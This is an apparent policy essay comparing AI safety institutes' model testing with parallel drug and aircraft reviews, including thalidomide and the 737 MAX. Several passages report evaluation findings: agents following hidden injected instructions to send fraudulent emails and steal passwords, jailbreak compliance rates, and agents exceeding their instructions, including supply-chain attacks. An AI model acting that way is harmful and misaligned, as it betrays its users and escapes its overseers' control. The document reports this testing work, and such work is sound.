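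The NCSC interpreted the result using its knowledge of British networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, given the security practices his agency often sees. But he warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

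An American agency could tell American companies much the same about their networks, but it would be less able to judge how many British hospitals or councils still run old systems they can't update. Each country needs someone who knows how exposed it is, even though the danger is the same everywhere.

### Chinese models and Chinese state narratives

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, included one subject that few other institutes would have chosen. In September 2025, NIST announced that the centre had compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Most covered familiar subjects such as software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

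CAISI tested whether hidden instructions could make an agent act against its user. In simulations, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents using leading American models. Some agents that obeyed sent fraudulent emails or stole their users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. UK AISI would probably have found these weaknesses too, since it also tries to break models' safeguards.

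CAISI then measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party claims that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models. That ratio could mean 8 answers in 100 compared with 2, or 80 compared with 20, which would pose very different levels of danger to users.

It is reasonable to test whether chatbots repeat government propaganda, because millions of people get information from them and could be misled without noticing. But testers have to decide which claims count as state narratives and which of those are misleading. The Trump administration has an interest in the result because it wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones. A British or Japanese institute could make the finding more convincing by repeating the test with claims it chose itself.

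CAISI's test also leaves out claims by the American government. An American institute is unlikely to investigate whether American models favour the White House's version of events, and a foreign one could do so more easily. UK AISI has done related work on whether chatbots mislead voters and on what makes AI persuasive. Persuasiveness matters because a false claim does more damage if the model is good at convincing people. Together, the British and American projects cover more of this danger than either does alone.

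UK AISI tests Chinese models too, and like CAISI it has assessed the hacking abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also warned that the safeguards of downloadable models are easy to get around because nobody controls access to the models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The political test is the clearest difference between what the two governments look for.

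### Different questions about chemistry

DualChem shows that governments can also differ within a subject they share. Its 600 questions cover designing molecules, making chemicals and managing information. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, so refusing anything that sounds malicious isn't enough to protect people. Scale says the American government chose chemistry when the company asked where to begin.

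Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. FedScoop reported that Scale's researchers had expected the models to answer more readily when the benefits were high and the risks low, but found no such pattern.

UK AISI's private chemistry questions had mainly measured whether models know as much as people with doctorates, who scored 48%. An institute that used only those questions would learn how much a model knows, but not whether it can tell a risky request from a safe one. DualChem therefore adds to the published British work. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, also argued that governments need their own unseen tests because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

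Scale worked with the American centre on DualChem, but people in other countries could have written the questions. The centre could share DualChem privately with UK AISI, which would give Britain most of the benefit without another team having to write 600 questions. However, Britain would also inherit any mistakes in DualChem.

### Whether the differences are only in what institutes publish

The table lists only what governments have made public, which can make their priorities look more different than they are. Suppose two institutes test for the same 10 dangers, but one publishes eight results and the other three. If each chooses which results to publish at random, then on average five or six of the dangers will appear to be covered only by the first institute.

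British and American tests may overlap more than the published record shows. CAISI has published little about its biology and chemistry tests of OpenAI's models. UK AISI kept its 2024 biology results private, and its *Trends Report* leaves out the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. CAISI could have a test for supply-chain attacks much like UK AISI's and be unable or unwilling to say so.

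Money and access explain other gaps. UK AISI has a larger budget than the American centre, so it can cover more subjects even if both would rank them in the same order. It could not test Mythos 5.1 before launch because Anthropic had not given it the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in the month Mythos 5.1 launched, after months of talks, according to TNW. The missing reports do not show that Europeans weren't interested in the newer model.

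Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British, American and Japanese institutes were alike because all three grew out of the process that led to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The governments at that summit were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. The institutes then built their work around testing for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological misuse. Some critics thought the institutes had become too specialised and might neglect issues such as fairness and bias.

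A common list of dangers makes results easier to compare, but if the list omits a serious danger, three institutes may overlook it as easily as one. UK AISI found supply-chain attacks only after agents had attempted them in the real world, and it acknowledged that finding failures with no precedent is an unsolved problem. Having more governments test for the dangers agreed at Bletchley won't solve it, but a government that starts from its own accidents, crimes or laws has a better chance of finding such failures.

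### What only some governments know

Secret knowledge is the strongest reason to expect one government to find dangers that another would miss. Testers have to be able to recognize a dangerous answer. For ordinary chemistry or hacking, they can hire an academic or a private company to help. But few people outside the nuclear-armed states can tell whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon would work, and those who can are usually not allowed to discuss it.

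Suppose a model has 20 flaws that only someone with weapons experience would normally recognise, and an American team with that experience finds 12 of them. A Canadian institute without it might spot only 5% of such flaws, so it would add less than half a flaw on average. A French team as capable as the American one would add about five, provided it didn't tend to miss the same flaws. For this danger, testing by another government would find far more new flaws if that government had its own weapons experts.

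The same applies to some kinds of hacking. American and British intelligence agencies know about weaknesses and attacks that no public researcher has described. CAISI can call on the National Security Agency, and UK AISI on the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The NSA and GCHQ share a great deal, so their knowledge probably overlaps more than that of, say, the American and French governments.

Governments can't easily share this expertise. Even a list of questions without answers could reveal which steps in making a weapon matter most. A host state can tell its allies that a model passed a secret test, but they have to trust a result they can't check. It could also run the test for them and report only whether the model crossed an agreed limit. That would warn them of a danger but wouldn't help them find mistakes in the test.

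Governments can sometimes use secret knowledge to design a test and still publish the results. The NCSC advised on Zero Energy, and UK AISI could still report which models broke in, how long they took and what they cost. Other governments learned about a severe danger without learning the NCSC's secrets. This is harder with nuclear or biological weapons, where even a simple account of what a model got right could help an attacker.

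### Severe risks and local ones

Britain's work on agents that exceed their instructions seems to add the most to detecting severe risks. A supply-chain attack can reach thousands of organisations, and no American government test on the subject is public. American expertise in nuclear weapons and secret hacking methods probably matters just as much, but there the United States has the advantage as the host state, so this is more a reason for Britain to want American tests than for the United States to want British ones.

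Zero Energy and DualChem also deal with severe dangers, but their value comes mainly from good design and many months of work. One well-funded institute could have produced both, so they are stronger evidence for spending more on testing than for having several governments do it.

CAISI's measure of Chinese narratives and Singapore's tests in different languages mostly make testing more relevant to each country. They help governments learn whether a model misleads their citizens, follows their laws or protects them from common frauds. The tests are worthwhile even if they never uncover a threat to thousands of lives.

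Local tests can also occasionally reveal a severe danger. If a model refuses a fraudulent request in English but carries it out in Telugu, as happened with one of Kenya's tasks, it may also be easier to get help with a weapon in Telugu. Testers could check this by translating a sample of their most dangerous questions into languages that developers have neglected. They would need people who speak those languages and have permission to read the questions, and few governments have such people.

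## What medicines and aircraft regulators show about second reviews

AI testing is too new to show how often a second government catches what the first one missed. But national regulators have reviewed the same medicines and aircraft in parallel for decades, and in a few famous cases later events showed which of them had been right.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* describes how companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier and had never reviewed a drug for the agency.

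The law gave the FDA 60 days to review a drug. If the reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete, the company had to resubmit it with more data, and the 60 days began again. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a chemist working with Kelsey found mistakes in the translations of German documents. A pharmacologist thought the animal studies were a poor guide to the danger for humans, because animals absorb thalidomide badly. Kelsey herself found that many of the doctors' reports read more like advertisements than scientific studies. On 10 November, as the deadline arrived, she wrote to Merrell that its animal and human studies were incomplete and that it had not examined long-term safety, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

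Kelsey also rejected a second set of studies. In early 1961, she read in the *British Medical Journal* that some long-term users of thalidomide had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. European pharmacies were already selling the drug only on prescription for the same reason, but that news took months to reach the FDA, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). By May, Kelsey was wondering what the drug might do to a fetus. In September, she raised this with Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, who wanted thalidomide on sale by Christmas. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of the conversation.

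At the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia suggested that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects. By the time Germany and several other countries had taken it off the market, about 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. In March 1962, Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. American doctors had already received samples, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the country (Hektoen International, 2017).

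Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without proof of safety, which the company couldn't supply. Because the company needed her approval, her refusal kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad had found that it causes birth defects. She did not discover this danger herself, and her review benefited from evidence from other countries, where harm to patients revealed both the nerve damage and the birth defects.

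The case doesn't show that protection increases with the number of governments. Dozens of governments did not keep thalidomide off the market, and it is unclear how many of them had really reviewed it. If few had, Kelsey's work was closer to a first review than a second one.

### How often American and European drug regulators agree

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) usually reach the same decision on new drugs. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, compared 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. The initial decisions matched in 91% of cases. Paquet reports that this rose to 98% after companies had resubmitted some applications and asked for others to be re-examined.

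Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that in eight cases the FDA initially declined a drug that the EMA approved, and in one case the reverse happened. In the end, the agencies disagreed about only two drugs, a fertility treatment and a treatment for muscular dystrophy, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications and rejected the other 5% at random, they would still make the same decision about 90% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Drugs that at least one regulator doubted, or that they had to judge early, are a better test of whether two regulators judge alike.

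*Considering Global Development?* covers the early decisions on whether to give a promising drug special status, which brings extra help during its development. Companies can ask either agency for this status, and both agencies considered 176 of the same requests. Both granted 55 and both turned down 57, counting requests that companies withdrew, and they split on the other 64. If each agency had granted as many requests as it did but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on at most half.

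*New drug submissions in Canada* covers drugs that Canada refused or that companies withdrew there. Companies also submitted ten of these to the European Medicines Agency, which approved six. Two of the six approvals followed a Canadian withdrawal even though both regulators had considered the same information.

| Decisions compared | Number | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US and Europe, initial decision | 107 | 91% |
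| New drugs, US and Europe, final decision | 107 | 98% |
| Requests for special status, US and Europe | 176 | 64% |
| Drugs refused or withdrawn in Canada, then reviewed in Europe | 10 | 40% |

Testing an unreleased AI model is probably more like judging a request for special status than approving a finished drug. The evidence is thin, and the testers have to predict what will happen when many more people use the product.

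### The same evidence from the same company

When the FDA and the EMA reached different decisions about new drugs, the most common reason was that they disagreed about how well the drug worked. According to the EMA, the next most common reason was that they had seen different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes had an additional trial or longer follow-up of the same patients.

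Brennan quotes the comparison by Kashoki and colleagues, which found that when the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA had already seen during its first review. Many of the disagreements therefore arose because the agencies had different evidence, and they disappeared once both had the data.

High agreement could mean that both agencies review drugs reliably, or that both relied on the same trials from the same company and inherited any errors in them. We can't tell which from this study, because it compares the agencies' decisions with each other and not with what later happened to patients. Staff of the two agencies wrote the study, and they took the high agreement as a sign that the agencies' cooperation was working.

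A second agency that reviews the same trial data may not catch a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver damage in one patient in 10,000, and the company has tested it on 3,000 people. There is a 74% chance that none of them suffered the damage. If so, both agencies will miss the danger however carefully they read the results, which makes their misses completely correlated. If the second agency requires another trial with 3,000 new people, the chance that neither trial includes a case falls to 55%.

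Reviewers can interpret the same evidence differently. The FDA approved Endari, a treatment for sickle cell disease, because patients who took it in the main trial made fewer hospital visits on average than those who took a placebo. In 2019, the EMA's experts concluded that the trial had not shown this benefit. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved first. It found that 19 of the EMA's 28 later approvals relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA's in at least one part of the analysis.

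The gap may also be widening for rare-disease drugs. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, found growing differences between American and European decisions on them. In some of these cases, the EMA had authorised the drug, and the decisions differed only on whether it qualified for a special legal status.

Most of the known disagreements are about whether a drug works well enough. Refusing an ineffective drug protects patients from its side effects, but it doesn't uncover a hidden danger. These studies therefore give little reason to think a second agency often discovers dangers by reading an application that another competent agency has already read.

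### Relying on each other's factory inspections

American and European regulators have gone further in avoiding duplicate inspections of drug factories. Under an agreement that took effect in November 2017, each side can rely on the other's inspections instead of sending its own staff.

The FDA and European regulators spent years building the necessary trust. From 2014, FDA experts watched European officials audit the inspectors of each of the EU's 28 member states, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). The FDA also checked every country's protections against conflicts of interest and arranged to exchange confidential reports. It finished this work for the most common type of inspection in July 2019. By December, it had postponed 157 inspections in the EU because it could use European findings. According to the FDA's quality report for 2019, quoted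 in *MRA*, the agency's routine European inspections fell by 25%.

The savings have grown since then. The FDA recognised 206 routine inspections by foreign regulators in the 2024 fiscal year and 392 in 2025, 368 of them in the EU, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

FDA's *Inspections of Establishments* allows a rough estimate of the savings. In the 2024 fiscal year, the agency spent about $95.8 million on 1,031 inspections of foreign drug and device factories, or about $93,000 each. If the recognised inspections of 206 factories each replaced an average FDA inspection, the agreement saved about $19 million that year. The true figure is probably lower, because the FDA would not have visited all of those factories itself.

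The agreement could also help inspectors find more dangers. An inspector who doesn't have to visit a well-run factory in Germany can visit a riskier one elsewhere, which is one of the FDA's stated aims. But there is little evidence about whether this has made medicines safer. Abdoo reports that a committee of the US National Academies looked at such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems. The number of repeat inspections avoided shows how much work the agencies saved, but not whether anyone missed a contaminated drug as a result.

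The FDA and the EMA still decide separately whether to approve a drug. They rely on each other's factory inspections, which check facts against a detailed standard, but only after years of auditing each other. AI institutes that want mutual recognition have no settled standard and, as far as is publicly known, have not audited one another in a comparable way.

### How Europe came to approve the Boeing 737 MAX

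Aircraft regulators rely on each other more heavily than medicines regulators do. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and foreign authorities then validate that decision, usually by checking selected parts of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certification.

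A safety agreement between the United States and the EU took effect in May 2011. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had progressively reduced European involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

EASA did its own checks rather than simply signing the American papers. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that staff concentrated on the main new features they had been told about, new difficulties in meeting the rules, and differences between American and European requirements. They looked closely at the engines, cockpit displays and wing spoilers, and at how pilots would deal with false airspeed readings.

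But nobody had adequately pointed out to them that a piece of software called MCAS was new or critical. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wings met the air, so a fault in that sensor could set it off in normal flight. Boeing had not recognised how dangerous this was. It had classed an unintended activation as a "major" failure, below the two most serious categories, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Both the FAA and EASA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

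On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA issued emergency instructions on what pilots should do if the nose kept moving down. EASA endorsed and published them the same day, and airlines went on flying the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

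EASA's endorsement of the FAA's instructions in November was another second review that added little. In later simulator sessions, EASA found that a sensor failure gave pilots too much to do at once under the procedures of the time. If it had run those sessions before the endorsement, it might have found the problem before the second crash.

### What regulators did after the second crash

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash. That day, the FAA told other countries that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and pilot training, but it let the aircraft keep flying. EASA suspended the aircraft's flights in Europe on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. The Chinese and European regulators acted before the FAA without carrying out any new tests. The two crashes looked alike, and the regulators could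 stop flights without American permission.

The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities and NASA to join it in a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) of how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how the team questioned FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks studying documents held by Boeing. None of the FAA's members on the team had worked on the original certification.

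AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the team found the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked and had only "limited involvement" in overseeing it. The FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, who faced "undue pressures". PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so information that Boeing didn't give the FAA didn't reach EASA either.

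Part of the problem was the rules. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and regulators had to check the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately deal with the combined effect of many changes. Boeing had also made MCAS much more aggressive during development. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the consequences of that change. He warned that an aircraft could meet every rule and still be unsafe.

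EASA reviewed the aircraft very differently after it was grounded. About 20 of its experts worked on the review for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They examined the whole flight control system, audited Boeing and one of its suppliers, and had EASA's own pilots carry out flight and simulator tests.

This work uncovered problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail without a command from the pilots, so Boeing had to separate the wires. When EASA's pilots flew certain combinations of failures in a simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had also not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect approaches that need very precise navigation. EASA ran its own tests, was not satisfied with the results and banned the 737 MAX from those approaches.

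Before flights could resume, EASA required new flight control software, a working alert on every aircraft to warn when the two angle sensors disagreed, changes to the wiring and manuals, and extra training for pilots. Each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers. EASA approved the return to service in January 2021.

Most of this comes from EASA's own account, and the agency had reason to stress its thoroughness after approving the aircraft in 2017. It worked alongside the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, so some of the improvements might have happened without it. Many of the weaknesses it found were not immediate dangers. But skill alone does not easily explain the difference between the two European reviews, since the same agency carried out both.

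### What the successful reviews had in common

Kelsey in 1961 and EASA after 2019 both obtained evidence that was missing from the original approvals. Kelsey demanded better studies and followed reports from abroad, and EASA put its own pilots in the simulator. In 2017 and again in November 2018, EASA had started from what the FAA and Boeing told it, and it missed the same danger they did.

The power to refuse approval was not enough by itself. EASA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX in 2017, but it had no reason to, because it didn't know what to ask about MCAS. That power later gave Boeing a strong reason to cooperate, because Boeing had to change the aircraft or lose the European market, just as Merrell had to produce better studies or do without American sales.

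We should be careful about drawing a general rule from two disasters. People remember Kelsey because thalidomide turned out to be dangerous. If a reviewer had delayed a safe and useful drug for equally good reasons, she would have harmed the patients who needed it, and few people would remember her. The FDA eventually approved most of the drugs it had initially declined between 2014 and 2016, so some American patients waited longer than Europeans for drugs that both agencies approved.

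Relying on a good regulator also works most of the time. When JATR reported, only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than 10 years. If foreign authorities had spent 20 months reviewing each American aircraft, they would usually have found nothing so serious.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI institutes have an advantage over many drug reviewers because they run the model themselves instead of reading a company's account of its own trials. A British test of an American model is therefore more like EASA's simulator sessions than EASA's 2017 validation. But the institutes could still overlook an important feature if the developer doesn't tell them about it, as EASA overlooked MCAS.

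Most AI institutes also can't block a release. If Kelsey could only have given advice, Merrell could have ignored it and had thalidomide on sale by Christmas. A developer that has promised to cooperate voluntarily may still follow an institute's advice, because it doesn't want to release a dangerous product or have the institute publish the flaw. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can impose fines.

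Time is an even bigger difference. EASA's 20 experts put in about 400 person-months of work. Twenty people at an AI institute testing a model for three weeks would put in about 14 person-months, roughly a thirtieth as much. Most of EASA's effort also came after two crashes, when the aircraft was grounded and Boeing badly needed approval. Institutes test AI models before anything has gone wrong, while the developer is preparing to launch.

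More time wouldn't solve this problem, because the models change too quickly. Thalidomide is the same molecule today as it was in 1960, so a good review of it stays useful. A 20-month review of GPT-6 Astra that began at its release in September 2026 would end in May 2028, and UK AISI has already tested a later version. The 737 MAX is a closer match than thalidomide, because AI developers also build new versions from old ones. Testers who look only at what has changed may miss a danger that comes from several changes together.

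Even a government that could ban a model would gain less protection than a drug or aircraft regulator does. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide protected most Americans, because the drug harmed the children of women who took it. China and Europe could keep the 737 MAX out of their airspace while it still flew in the United States. But if Britain banned an American model that was good at hacking, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a British hospital. The ban would make the British safer only if it led the developer to fix the model for everyone, or if it gave the hospital enough warning to improve its defences.
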